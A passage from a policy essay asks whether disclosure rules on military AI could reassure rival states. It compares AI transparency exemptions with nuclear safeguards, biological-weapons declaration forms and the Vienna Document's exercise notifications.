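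China and the United States also talk directly. Their Lima statement of 2024 and the understanding that Scott Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit in November 2026 are both promises of human control, and neither involves disclosing which systems exist. The incident channel they agreed on in September 2026 could reveal more. If an American drone strayed towards a Chinese ship and Washington used the channel to explain that the drone's software had failed, China would learn that AI had been steering it, but only during the emergency and only if American officials decided to say so. It is unclear whether the two governments held the AI dialogue they had planned for November as a separate meeting.

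### What states might declare to one another

A confidence-building measure is a declaration, notification or similar step that reduces mistrust without limiting weapons. Michael Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Casey Mahoney proposed such measures for military AI in 2020. Fujimoto and Benz explain that the aim was to make the leading AI countries more open with each other about military AI research while national programmes were still young.

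Horowitz and Paul Scharre developed the idea in a 2021 report. They suggested that states be more open about how they test military AI, put recognisable markings on autonomous vehicles, keep them out of agreed areas, and adopt rules for incidents between them, modelled on a Cold War agreement about encounters at sea. They also wanted nuclear-armed states to commit to human control over launch decisions.

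A rival could check some of these steps more easily than others. Its navy could see whether autonomous boats entered a closed area or carried the right markings, but it could not tell from the markings whether a boat was steering itself that day or following radio orders. A description of test procedures would be even harder to confirm, because the rival would have to trust that the army followed them. But the description would reveal little that an enemy could exploit, so a government might be more willing to give it.

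In Geneva, several governments suggested that a new UN working group on military AI should focus on specific topics such as confidence-building measures. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, has studied these measures for several years, and in June 2026 it opened a centre for AI, peace and security. According to Just Security, the centre could host exchanges before and after governments create a working group, but could not replace one. It is unclear whether the General Assembly created the group in its autumn session.

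Voluntary exchanges of information would avoid Russia's main objection in Geneva, which was to binding measures. American officials object more broadly that letting the UN determine AI's future violates national sovereignty, and according to Just Security, the current administration would almost certainly not join a UN process. Other states could start without the United States and let it join later. But the United States is the country China most wants to understand, so an exchange without it would do little to reassure China and would give Chinese officials less reason to contribute anything useful.

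The United States and Russia might agree to take part if decisions required consensus, because either could then block a decision it disliked. But either could also block a declaration form that covered anything sensitive.

Even willing governments would have to agree on what to count. The long-running UN talks on autonomous weapons show how hard that is. Bruun and colleagues report that India, Japan and Singapore wanted the term to cover only weapons that can identify, select and engage a target by themselves. Most other states thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and feared that listing "identify" separately would narrow the definition too much. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal", which other governments feared would create a loophole for weapons that injure people or damage objects without killing. Under a narrow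 enough definition, a state could file an honest declaration that left out most of the weapons its neighbours worried about.

Fujimoto and Benz raise the more basic problem that nobody has a test for AI equivalent to the physical measurements nuclear inspectors can rely on, which experts on both sides accept. Researchers who study the inner workings of models cannot yet produce evidence that all AI experts would accept as conclusive. So an inspector with a copy of a model could not prove that it would never recommend a certain kind of attack, and could learn even less about which office was using it.

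Other states could still compare an unverified declaration with their own intelligence, as they could with a published inventory. But a false declaration about software is less likely to be exposed than one about missile silos, because outsiders have fewer ways to notice a hidden program.

### Notifying a legislature first

A government that will not describe its military AI to a rival might still describe it to its own legislature. In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) propose such disclosure to legislatures for AI that can start an offensive cyber operation without a human approving each attack. The rule would cover operations that might affect civilian infrastructure, but not purely defensive tools.

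Within 72 hours of authorising such a system, the government would have to notify an oversight committee with access to classified material. The notice would confirm that officials had recorded who deployed the system and which commander was responsible, and had assessed whether the likely harm was proportionate. It would also describe the scope of the targets and the foreseeable side effects. The committee would not receive the underlying classified evidence, but it could hold a closed session to question the staff who had carried out the review. It would then publish a redacted summary.

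The closed questioning is meant to make false notices harder to sustain. An official can easily write a misleading page, but several reviewers would find it harder to keep a false story consistent when committee members ask who checked the authorisation and what they considered. Malik and colleagues say they know of no direct test of this idea. They also cite older research suggesting that legislators tend to avoid such laborious inspection and wait for someone else to raise an alarm.

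Existing law is a more immediate obstacle. Malik and colleagues compared oversight bodies in the United Kingdom, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia, and concluded that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. The statutes that give these bodies access to secrets often bar them from information about particular ongoing operations. Most of these countries would therefore have to change their laws before they could adopt the proposal.

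The time limit is also generous. It starts when officials authorise the system, so a fast attack could be over before the committee heard of it. In 2017, the Russian malware NotPetya spread by itself, did much of its harm within hours, and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage across 65 countries.

Malik and colleagues want to make governments answerable to their own citizens, and do not present the notice as a way to reassure other states. A rival would see only the edited summary. If it learned that a committee had questioned the reviewers and found the safeguards adequate, it might worry slightly less about a runaway cyber weapon. But the summary would also confirm that the government had authorised a cyber weapon. Malik and colleagues point out that no Chinese institution has a mandate comparable to those of the British and American committees, so China could not easily offer an equivalent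 in return.

### Inspecting chips

Some researchers would rely on inspections because they expect rival states to distrust each other's declarations. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) outline a treaty led by the United States and China that would stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. It would ban the largest training runs and put large clusters of AI chips in monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Clusters equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would be illegal outside these facilities.

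Inspectors can check chips much more easily than intentions, because frontier development needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. They would first check whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. Knowing this would help limit how capable AI becomes and could ease the fear that a rival was secretly racing ahead. But inspectors would need to see an existing model's data and instructions to learn whether it was summarising hospital notes or ranking targets. Scher and colleagues accept that even their narrower checks could leak sensitive information, and a government would have far more to lose if inspectors could read its armed forces' instructions to a model.

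## How older arms-control agreements handled exempted military activity

Arms inspectors have worked around military secrets for decades, and the resulting compromises are good evidence of what states will tolerate. Nuclear safeguards let a state exempt some military activity from inspection. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are asked to declare their biological defence programmes, and under the Vienna Document, European armies exchanged military data and observed each other's exercises.

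### Nuclear fuel for submarines

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, every party except the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom has given up nuclear weapons and must accept safeguards. Under safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounting and inspections to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to bombs. The treaty requires safeguards only for "peaceful nuclear activities". A submarine reactor is military but is not a weapon, so the treaty neither bans it nor requires inspectors to check its fuel.

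Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, sets out how a state can withdraw material for such a purpose. The state must:

- inform the IAEA of the activity and show that it breaks no earlier promise to use the material only peacefully
- undertake not to make nuclear weapons with the material while it is outside safeguards
- report the quantity and composition of the material, and any exports of it
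- put the material back under safeguards when it returns to peaceful use.

The IAEA has to agree to each arrangement, but only to its timing, procedures and reporting. Under paragraph 14, this agreement must not involve approval or classified knowledge of the military activity. In *Six Questions on Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards*, Mayhew (2023) traces this limit to the drafting committee. The IAEA's director general had proposed that its Board of Governors, a group of member states, approve every arrangement. Committee members objected that no government should be able to block a use the treaty allowed.

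Paragraph 14 therefore hides the reactor's design and everything the submarine does, but it leaves a record of how much uranium has gone to the navy. The EU's AI Act requires no such record when an army adopts a civilian AI system.

### Australia and Brazil test the rule

No state had made a paragraph 14 arrangement when Mayhew wrote in 2023. Australia and Brazil are now negotiating the first ones.

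Australia plans to acquire eight nuclear-powered submarines through AUKUS, its partnership with the United Kingdom and the United States. Their sealed reactors will contain weapons-grade uranium and never need refuelling. In *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, Rauf (2026) describes as a loophole paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, which lets states withdraw naval reactor fuel from safeguards. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium as enough for one bomb, so 1,000 kilograms outside safeguards is enough for 40. Australia has promised not to enrich uranium, reprocess fuel or open the reactors, but Rauf asks whether a later government could reverse this.

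The Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna has told the IAEA Board that, under the AUKUS agreement, Australia's partners cannot send it any nuclear material until it has an arrangement with the IAEA. The mission's *Agenda item 11* (2026) reported in June that talks on the arrangement were continuing. The talks cover the "material balance area", the zone in which inspectors compare the material entering with the material leaving. Inspectors have already visited relevant places in Australia and taken environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared nuclear work. The three partners say the IAEA will be able to confirm, throughout each submarine's life, that nobody has diverted its fuel, but they have not explained publicly how it will do that while a submarine is at sea.

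Brazil is designing its own reactor, which will use low-enriched uranium that is unsuitable for bombs without further enrichment. Brazil's rules come from an agreement with Argentina, the IAEA and a joint Brazilian-Argentine inspectorate, but they closely resemble paragraph 14. According to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), Brazil let inspectors visit the relevant facilities in 2022 and later gave them updated design information for a prototype reactor on land. In September 2024 the inspectors tested a procedure for checking the building against that information without revealing secret details.

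The IAEA also compared official reports with the news. After press reports in March 2024 that France would help with the submarines, it asked France for any relevant information. France replied more than five months later that its cooperation had begun in 2008 and concerned the conventional parts.

It will be a long time before anyone sees how the Brazilian arrangement works at sea. Petrov (2026) reports in *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* that the first submarine is 13 years late.

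So far, the talks have reassured friends more than rivals. In November 2025, Japan's representative welcomed the faster pace of Brazil's discussions (Shimizu (2025), in *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*). China, which has more reason than most to worry about Australia's submarines, keeps putting AUKUS on the Board's agenda. In September 2026, the AUKUS partners called this politically motivated and defended Australia's right to negotiate in confidence (FCDO (2026), in *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026*). They promised to send the finished arrangement to the Board for "appropriate action", which might mean less than a vote to approve it. Rauf complains that after more than four years, member states still know little about the reactors or the fuel.

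China would probably object to the submarines however good the safeguards were, so its complaints are weak evidence about whether inspection would work. They do illustrate a limit of safeguards, since the IAEA might be able to certify that Australian uranium has not gone into a bomb, but it has no authority to say how Australia would use the submarines in a war with China.

Each arrangement also sets a precedent for the next applicant. South Korea announced in late 2025 that it too wants nuclear-powered submarines, and Rauf recalls that the country once failed to report enrichment and plutonium experiments to the IAEA.

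### What Washington may withhold from inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a large nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA responded with the Model Additional Protocol, approved in 1997, under which states declare more of their nuclear work and inspectors can visit more places. As a nuclear-weapon state, the United States did not have to accept any of this, but it signed its own version in 1998, which took effect in 2009.

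The American version adds a national-security exclusion, which lets the United States keep inspectors away from any activity "with direct national security significance" and from places and information connected with it. The State Department's analysis in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002) says the United States has sole discretion over what qualifies. It states that undeclared nuclear material and activities will exist, some of them at civilian sites, and adds, "The Agency knows and accepts that this will be the case."

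Congress made part of the exclusion mandatory in 2006. The U.S. Code's *Protection of certain information* bars officials from declaring any current or former Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance, or opening one to inspection under the protocol.

The Pentagon still has to consider individual cases. Under a procurement rule, *National security exclusion*, a contractor may notify a Pentagon programme manager that it has to report an activity under the protocol. The manager must then assess whether and how inspectors could have access, or justify an exclusion in writing. The Pentagon's blanket exemption from the public AI inventories requires no such decision.

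Under the protocol, the United States declares only unclassified activities that it can open to inspectors enough for them to verify the declaration. Its declarations therefore have large gaps, but inspectors can check what is declared. An AI inventory, by contrast, contains many more entries that no outsider has a right to check.

### How managed access works

Where civilian nuclear work takes place beside secret military work, the United States can offer managed access instead of excluding the whole site. Managed access is inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. Possible limits listed by the State Department include removing sensitive papers, covering equipment, logging off computers and restricting samples to the purpose of the visit. In exceptional cases, only individual inspectors may enter certain parts of a building.

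If the IAEA wanted to visit a civilian research reactor at a weapons laboratory, inspectors would normally give at least 24 hours' notice, though they could give as little as two hours if they were already inspecting the site. The laboratory's staff could use that time to lock away documents and cover machines along the route. The U.S. Code's *IAEA inspections and visits* requires government staff to accompany the inspectors at all times. The inspectors could compare the equipment in the reactor hall with the American declaration and take samples there, but they could not take samples in the corridor. They would learn whether the United States had described the reactor accurately, but very little about the weapons work next door.

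This works because the inspectors have a narrow question about a physical object, and most of the secrets are in different rooms from the reactor. Inspectors can still check whether uranium is missing when a computer is covered, but covering the computers would make an inspection of military AI pointless.

### Why a nuclear power let inspectors in

The United States offered to accept inspections mainly to persuade its allies to do the same. In the 1960s, countries such as Germany and Japan worried that safeguards would raise their companies' costs and expose trade secrets, while American competitors escaped both problems. In 1967, President Lyndon Johnson therefore offered to open American nuclear facilities, except those with national-security significance, to the same safeguards. In the letter accompanying the State Department's analysis, Secretary of State Colin Powell later called the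 offer "critical" to winning these countries over. During the negotiations on the Model Additional Protocol, many governments asked the United States to make a similar offer.

Powell was trying to persuade the Senate to approve the protocol, so he had reason to emphasise its diplomatic value. But his explanation fits the text, which contains no disarmament commitments. Congress gave a similar reason in the U.S. Code's *Findings*, where it described American acceptance as completely voluntary and hoped that it would encourage other states to follow.

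The inspections could reassure a German manufacturer that it was competing on fair terms, but they gave Soviet and later Russian planners no information about American warheads. The national-security exemption did not prevent this reassurance because the people Washington wanted to reassure were not worried about the exempted activities.

### Declaring biodefence programmes

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but permits work with dangerous microbes for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". An army can therefore grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine. Outsiders may find it hard to tell this from weapons research, which is why Vaynman and Volpe put modern biotechnology in their "dead zone".

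In 1986 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange information every year to reduce suspicion, and in 1991 they expanded the exchange. The forms are due by 15 April and cover the previous calendar year. Several deal with public health or law, such as those on unusual outbreaks of disease, vaccine factories and national legislation. Another covers offensive and defensive biological programmes since 1946.

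The form most relevant to a rival asks whether the state has a biological defence programme. If so, the state should describe the programme's aims and main areas of research, its total funding and where the money comes from, and the share of the work that contractors do. For each main facility, the form asks for:

- its location and the floor area of its laboratories, by level of containment
- the number of staff, divided into military and civilian, and their scientific fields
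- the funding for research, development and testing
- the microbes and toxins it studies, and any outdoor experiments with aerosols
- its policy on publishing results, with a list of recent papers.

The form is almost the reverse of a national-security exemption, because its subject is the military programme. A foreign government can compare budgets and laboratory space from year to year and ask about a sudden increase. The form has no questions about which vaccines failed or which detectors an enemy could evade. A state may also share its answers only with other parties to the agreement, although some states, including the United States, publish theirs.

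Participation has grown slowly. Fewer than 20 states filed in 1987 and about 70 in 2010. In 2021 just over 90 filed, more than half the membership for the first time. The number has since risen above 100, out of nearly 190 parties. Some of the states that don't file have no biodefence programme and little to report, so the forms cover more of the world's biodefence than the overall rate suggests. States that do file may still leave parts of a form blank.

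The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate to check the answers states give on their forms. Its small support unit in Geneva collects and distributes the forms without assessing them. In July 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections. American officials argued that it would not detect cheating and would endanger biodefence and commercial secrets.

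The Soviet Union is the clearest example of how unreliable an unchecked form can be. It took part in the exchange from the beginning while running the largest germ-weapons programme in history, in violation of the convention. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992, after defectors had exposed it. Foreign governments that trusted the Soviet forms before then would have been badly misled.

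Visits were more informative but did not always change minds. In December 1991 a Soviet delegation toured four American sites that Moscow suspected of weapons work. Ken Alibek, a leader of the Soviet programme who was on the trip and later moved to the United States, wrote in his memoir that the trip convinced him the Americans had no such weapons, but that officials in Moscow wanted a report saying the opposite. In 1992 the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia agreed to further visits. They inspected several civilian sites over the next two years, but the process broke down over access to military ones.

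### The American projects revealed in 2001

On 4 September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed three secret American biodefence projects:

- **Clear Vision.** The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had a contractor build and test copies of a small Soviet bomb designed to spread germs. The copies had no fuse, and the tests used harmless substitutes.
- **Bacchus.** A Pentagon agency built a small germ plant in the Nevada desert from equipment anyone could buy, to find out whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. The plant made harmless relatives of the anthrax bacterium.
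- **Jefferson.** The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a genetically altered strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had developed, to check whether the American vaccine worked against it.

Bush administration officials said the projects were defensive and legal. Critics focused on the bomb. The convention allows microbes and toxins for protective purposes, but its separate ban on weapons and delivery equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes" has no such exception. Defenders could answer that a bomb without a fuse, built to learn about a threat, was not designed for hostile purposes. Government lawyers had disagreed about the project.

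The United States had not described these projects in its yearly forms, and critics said it should have. The instructions list aerobiology, the study of how microbes travel through air, as part of a defence programme, which seems to cover tests of a germ bomb. But a country must fill in the detailed form for a facility only if a "substantial proportion" of the facility's resources goes to the national programme. A contractor with many other clients might fall below that level. An intelligence agency could also argue that it was assessing a foreign threat and had no biodefence programme of its own.

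The critics have the better argument about the purpose of the forms, which is to prevent doubts about a state's intentions. A secret germ plant and a copy of a Soviet bomb are about as likely to raise such doubts as anything a laboratory could do. Their legal argument is weaker because the commitment to file the forms is political rather than legally binding, and the wording leaves room for omissions.

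According to the newspaper, officials said the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason for rejecting the inspection protocol that July. The American government considered its work defensive but feared that inspectors might see it differently. That fear was reasonable, because a foreign inspector who found a germ bomb in an American laboratory would have had only the Americans' word that it was for research.

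States can also use omissions from the forms to support accusations. In 2022 Russia alleged that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were part of a weapons programme, citing gaps in the American and Ukrainian yearly forms. The United States and Ukraine denied the charge. In November the UN Security Council rejected Russia's request for an investigation, with only Russia and China in favour. Fuller forms might have removed one of Russia's arguments, but they would hardly have satisfied a government already at war with Ukraine.

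### The Vienna Document

The Vienna Document is a set of confidence-building measures for conventional forces in Europe. States adopted the first version in 1990 and the latest in 2011. It applies to the 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, including Russia, the United States and Canada, and is politically rather than legally binding. Its zone is Europe as far east as the Urals, plus much of Central Asia, so it covers American and Canadian forces only when they are inside that zone.

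Each December the members send one another a list of their army and air-force units for the coming year, down to brigade or regiment, with the location, peacetime strength and major weapons of each. They also describe new types of equipment and their defence plans and budgets. The exchange leaves out warships, nuclear forces, ammunition stocks and war plans. Another member can learn that a brigade has 90 tanks at a certain base, but not how many are working or where they would go in a war.

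States must also announce large exercises 42 days in advance and invite observers to the largest ones. A requirement applies if an exercise reaches any one of the figures in its cell.

| Type of exercise | Advance notice | Observers |
|---|---|---|
| Land forces | 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 heavy artillery pieces | 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 heavy artillery pieces |
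| Landings by sea, helicopter or parachute | 3,000 troops | 3,500 troops |

Other members can check some of this. Each year, every state must accept up to three inspections of areas where a notifiable exercise may be under way. A team of up to four people can inspect the area for 48 hours, from the ground and the air, but the host can close off "sensitive points". On separate visits, foreign officers can compare individual units with the yearly figures.

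If a state notices unusual troop movements outside normal peacetime locations, it can demand an explanation, and the other state must answer within 48 hours. This rule covers unannounced activity and applies regardless of the size of an exercise.

Thirty-five states agreed to the inspections in Stockholm in 1986. The Soviet Union had long rejected foreign inspections as a cover for spying, but in August 1987 it let American officers watch an exercise near Minsk. Mikhail Gorbachev had already begun to improve relations with the West by then, so the inspections were at least as much a result of better relations as a cause of them.

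### Ways round the thresholds

A government can stay below the thresholds by dividing one large exercise into several smaller ones, each with its own commander. Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops for Zapad 2017, 300 fewer than would have obliged them to invite observers. Western governments also counted drills held elsewhere at the same time, and estimated that several times as many people took part. The Russian figure could have been accurate for the exercise as Russia defined it.

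States can also hold exercises without telling the troops in advance. Commanders do this because a surprise drill is the best test of readiness. The Vienna Document exempts such drills from its requirement of 42 days' notice. The host must only notify other states when the drill begins, and need not invite observers unless it lasts more than 72 hours. On 26 February 2014 Russia ordered a surprise exercise that it said involved 150,000 troops. Its forces began to seize Crimea the next day. When unarmed officers from other member states tried to enter Crimea in March under the Vienna Document, armed men turned them back.

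The inspection quota is another weakness. Three inspections a year is very few for a country the size of Russia, and a government friendly to Russia could use up one of them on a visit unlikely to find anything. After 2014, Western states proposed lower thresholds and more inspections, but changes require consensus and Russia refused.

In February 2022 Ukraine used the rule on unusual activities to ask about the Russian forces gathered near its borders. Russia did not answer within 48 hours, and it invaded on 24 February. Russia's silence was a warning because most states answer such requests, but the procedure did not reassure Ukraine or stop the attack.

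After the invasion, Russia stopped sending its yearly figures and stopped accepting inspections. The other members could still exchange data with one another, but few had been worried about each other.

Belarus still follows some of these practices. Before the Zapad exercise of September 2025, it said it would reduce the number of troops and move the main drills away from its western border. It also let American officers observe the exercise. Poland still closed its border with Belarus during the exercise. Russian drones had just entered Polish airspace, and the presence of observers could do little to reassure Poland after that.

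### Which protections would work for software

**Limited recipients.** Governments could easily exchange forms about military AI in confidence, as they do under the Vienna Document, and keep them from journalists, terrorists and commercial competitors. But this would inform a rival only if it received the forms or trusted whoever did. Under paragraph 14, the IAEA sees information that other governments do not, and they accept its conclusions because it has decades of experience with accounting and sampling. No international body has a comparable reputation for judging AI systems.

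**Aggregate figures.** The older agreements let states report totals and keep many details secret, because tanks, troops and laboratory space can be counted. The number of AI systems would be a poor measure of capability. Maven replaced several older systems, so the Pentagon's total would have fallen as its software became more powerful. Some items on the biodefence form would work better, particularly staff, annual spending and the names of the main facilities. A similar form for AI could add the number of specialised chips an armed force uses and the number of officers who receive targets from software. A rival could follow changes in these figures without learning how any system works.

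A form based on thresholds would invite states to divide their activities to stay under the limits, as the Vienna Document does. If an international form used the Pentagon's 500-user threshold for "major" AI systems, a ministry could split a system with 800 users into two products with 400 each. This would be much easier than dividing an army exercise, and harder for outsiders to detect because there would be no columns of vehicles to photograph.

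Some older arms-control agreements were reciprocal. The Vienna Document gave Russia and the NATO countries comparable information, and American companies accepted the same nuclear inspections as their German competitors. Governments could write equally balanced rules for AI, but missing information would be harder to replace if one side stopped complying. Other states can still photograph Russian tanks from space, but if China stopped reporting on its targeting software, Washington would have few other ways to learn about it.

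Inspection is the hardest protection to transfer to AI. Nuclear safeguards depend on uranium being in only one place at a time. If a navy withdraws 500 kilograms and returns 450, inspectors can demand an explanation for the missing 50. But if an air force copies a hospital's AI model, the hospital still has the original, and no accounts would show anything missing. Inspectors could count the air force's chips instead, but they still would not know which model the chips were running.

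Managed access would also be harder to use for a targeting system than for a nuclear site. At a nuclear site, the host can log off the computers and inspectors can still collect the evidence they need from metal and dust. To check the purpose of a targeting system, an inspector would need to see the screen, the instructions and probably some of the data, which the host most wants to hide. On a narrower visit, an inspector might still be able to watch a demonstration with invented targets and confirm that the software waits for an officer's approval. But the host could change that setting afterwards, as with a drone's firing mode.

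The Vienna Document's 48-hour rule would need the least adjustment, because it depends on behaviour that another state has already noticed. If an American sea drone began following Chinese submarines in a new area, China could ask whether it was operating as intended and whether a person was directing it. The United States could answer without disclosing the drone's software. China would have to decide whether to believe the answer, but it could compare the answer with what the drone did next.

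## What the cases share, and whether disclosure would reassure a rival

The table compares the main national-security exemptions. Its last column refers to the four military uses that most threaten a rival: nuclear command and early warning, tracking nuclear forces or leaders, offensive cyber operations, and autonomous weapons together with software that recommends targets.

| Case | Legal form of the exemption | Who decides that it applies | What stays visible | Which of the four uses it hides |
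|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Exclusion from the law's scope | The company or agency at first, then regulators and courts | Public entries for most civilian high-risk systems | All four |
| US AI inventories | Exemption for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and national security systems | OMB for whole agencies, civilian agencies for their own systems | About 3,600 civilian uses | All four |
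| US rules on autonomous weapons | Reports go to Congress instead of the public | The Pentagon, within limits set by Congress | The directive, and any waiver notice that becomes public | Autonomous weapons in service; the other uses mostly fall outside the rules |
| California and New York | Redaction, and a definition of risk that omits lawful federal activity | The developer, under state supervision | A model's general uses and the reason for a redaction | All four |
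| China | AI rules for public services only, plus a secrecy law | The Central Military Commission, for military secrets | A registry of public algorithms | All four, though procurement notices have exposed projects related to three |
| Council of Europe convention | Exclusion of defence, and an optional exemption for national security | The treaty for defence, each government for national security | Whatever each party's civilian rules require | All four |
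| UN panel and dialogue | A mandate limited to non-military AI | The General Assembly | Reports and debates on civilian AI | All four |

The rules were written for different purposes, from safer products to political control of online speech, but the last column hardly varies. None of the rules obliges a government to tell the public whether its armed forces use AI for any of the four tasks. Several also leave the first decision about an exemption to a body that may benefit from it, such as an agency that wants secrecy or a company with a military contract.

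The exemptions differ in the records they leave. When the AI Act does not cover a system, no one has to keep a file on it, so a regulator may have nothing to request. In California, a redacted report at least shows a rival that something has been withheld. This may make the rival more suspicious, but the full text stays on record for five years in case a court or a later government wants to release it.

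The United States mostly discloses rules, such as its directive on autonomous weapons. The PLA's procurement notices revealed facts about projects, but the PLA published them because it needed suppliers, not because a transparency law required it to.

### If legislators repealed the exemptions

Even if Congress made the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies publish AI inventories and ended the exemption for national security systems, agencies could still keep properly classified uses off the public list. Those include most of the uses that worry a rival. OMB would receive a fuller list than it has now, but the public would see little more than office and logistics software and perhaps a few unclassified targeting tools.

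Repealing the exemptions would achieve even less elsewhere. The EU's public database has no category for warfare, and California and New York do not require developers to name their customers. If China extended its AI rules to the armed forces, the State Secrets Law would still keep the information secret.

Official secrecy is much older and wider than any AI law. *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020), an article in the Yale Law Journal, examines how officials justify classified decisions, many of which never leave the executive branch. Military budgets are also partly secret. The Brennan Center counted at least $75 billion that the Pentagon had allocated to AI programmes since 2016, but it could not include secret programmes or those whose use of AI was unclear. Neither AI transparency laws nor their exemptions determined what it could count.

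The exemptions also do not stop a government from disclosing its military uses of AI when it has a reason to. According to Task & Purpose, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, stated in a sworn declaration that American forces had used AI to strike 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. His statement revealed more about the scale of AI targeting than any inventory form would have required.

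The exemptions explain why AI laws reveal so little about military use, but most of the secrecy would exist without them. A blanket exemption still adds some secrecy, because it spares officials from deciding whether a particular use needs it. If the Pentagon had to justify each omission, as its managers must when they keep nuclear inspectors away from a site, it might release some facts that it now withholds out of habit.

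### What capability and end use each reveal

The argument also assumes that capability is ambiguous and that end use is informative. Capability is less ambiguous when the evidence shows that a system cannot do something. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, observes that a drone with a chip designed for AI may still obey a human operator, but that a drone without one very probably cannot choose its own targets. Similarly, a rival could stop worrying about a model's use in hacking if the model failed every hacking test. But the leading general-purpose models pass so many capability tests that a rival could rule out little this way.

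Knowing a weapon's end use helps a rival, but end use can change faster than capability. Tan notes that some American weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous. A rival may care most about that policy in the short term, but its long-term plans have to account for what the weapons could do without it.

The assumption that the threatening uses are military holds up well. The main exception is AI research inside companies, which commercial secrecy hides.

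### Laws written for citizens

One objection to this argument is that legislators wrote these laws for citizens, not foreign militaries, so it is unfair to fault the laws for failing to reassure rival states.

This is a fair defence of the legislators, but laws can have effects that legislators did not intend. *Costly Concealment* (2022) describes one way domestic openness could reassure a foreign state. A government with aggressive plans has to discuss them with many people, and any of those discussions might leak. It can reduce the risk by watching its own staff and restricting who talks to whom, but both make its policies worse. A benign government can appear peaceful without these measures. The harder it is to hide internal discussions, the more a rival can learn from the absence of hostile signs. The article illustrates this with Germany's reassurances in July 1914.

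If this is right, reports to Congress could reassure Beijing a little even if Beijing never read them, because they increase the number of people who would notice an aggressive programme. National-security exemptions weaken this effect by keeping that number small. AI may also weaken it by reducing the number of people needed to do the work. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, report that with Maven, 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. A rival could reasonably conclude that far fewer people could now reveal a plan.

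### What intelligence services already see

Foreign governments can learn about a rival's military AI without published lists. Kallenborn describes several clues that a weapon chose its own target: a reaction too fast for a person, hundreds of drones that adapt to events together, wreckage with no means of receiving remote commands, and intercepted orders. Governments can also use public statements. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai noted that 1.3 million people had used the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform within five months of its launch, and inferred partly from this that the American military was moving generative AI into more sensitive work.

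These methods are best at finding weapons that have already been used in combat. Wreckage and reaction times provide no information about software that sorts missile warnings in a bunker.

An intelligence service can also misunderstand an activity it sees. In 1983 the Soviet Union misread a NATO exercise called Able Archer as a possible prelude to a nuclear strike. President Ronald Reagan softened his rhetoric when he learned of this, according to RUSI, a British defence research institute. Moscow had plenty of information about the exercise but no explanation of its purpose that Soviet officials trusted. Disclosure could in principle explain the purpose of military AI to a rival, if the rival believed it.

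### Cheap talk and costly signals

A rival may well not believe what a state discloses. Scholars call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. Two recent American assurances fit this description. President Trump told Time magazine in April 2026 that he would not let AI make lethal decisions, as Good Morning America (2026) reported. A month earlier, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, wrote on social media that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Both men may have been sincere, but a government that planned to hand such decisions to software would have said the same.

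CSET has described four ways to attach a cost to a signal about AI:

- **Tying hands.** A government makes a public commitment and would pay a political price for breaking it.
- **Sunk costs.** It spends money at the start that it cannot recover, for example on test facilities.
- **Installment costs.** It accepts continuing costs, such as keeping accounts of how data centres use their AI chips.
- **Reducible costs.** It pays at the start but may recover the money later, for example by investing in models that are easier to interpret.

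Cost alone does not make a signal informative, as the example with Bayes' rule showed. An expensive test range for military AI shows that a government wants reliable weapons, but an aggressor would want them too. A law that limited the use of force would better distinguish hostile states from benign ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) urges Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal force. The advocacy group is concerned with operational risk, not reassurance, but a president would find it harder to abandon a law than a remark to a magazine.

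Cheap talk can still have some value. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) models states that respond to a perceived threat by arming, changing allies or striking first. Because sounding hostile can provoke these responses, even cheap talk can change what an adversary believes. How much costly signals reassure a rival is also unsettled. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes a long dispute between scholars who think states must assume the worst about each other and those who think a benign state can always find a convincing signal, and notes that there was little empirical work on the question.

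### When the truth is alarming

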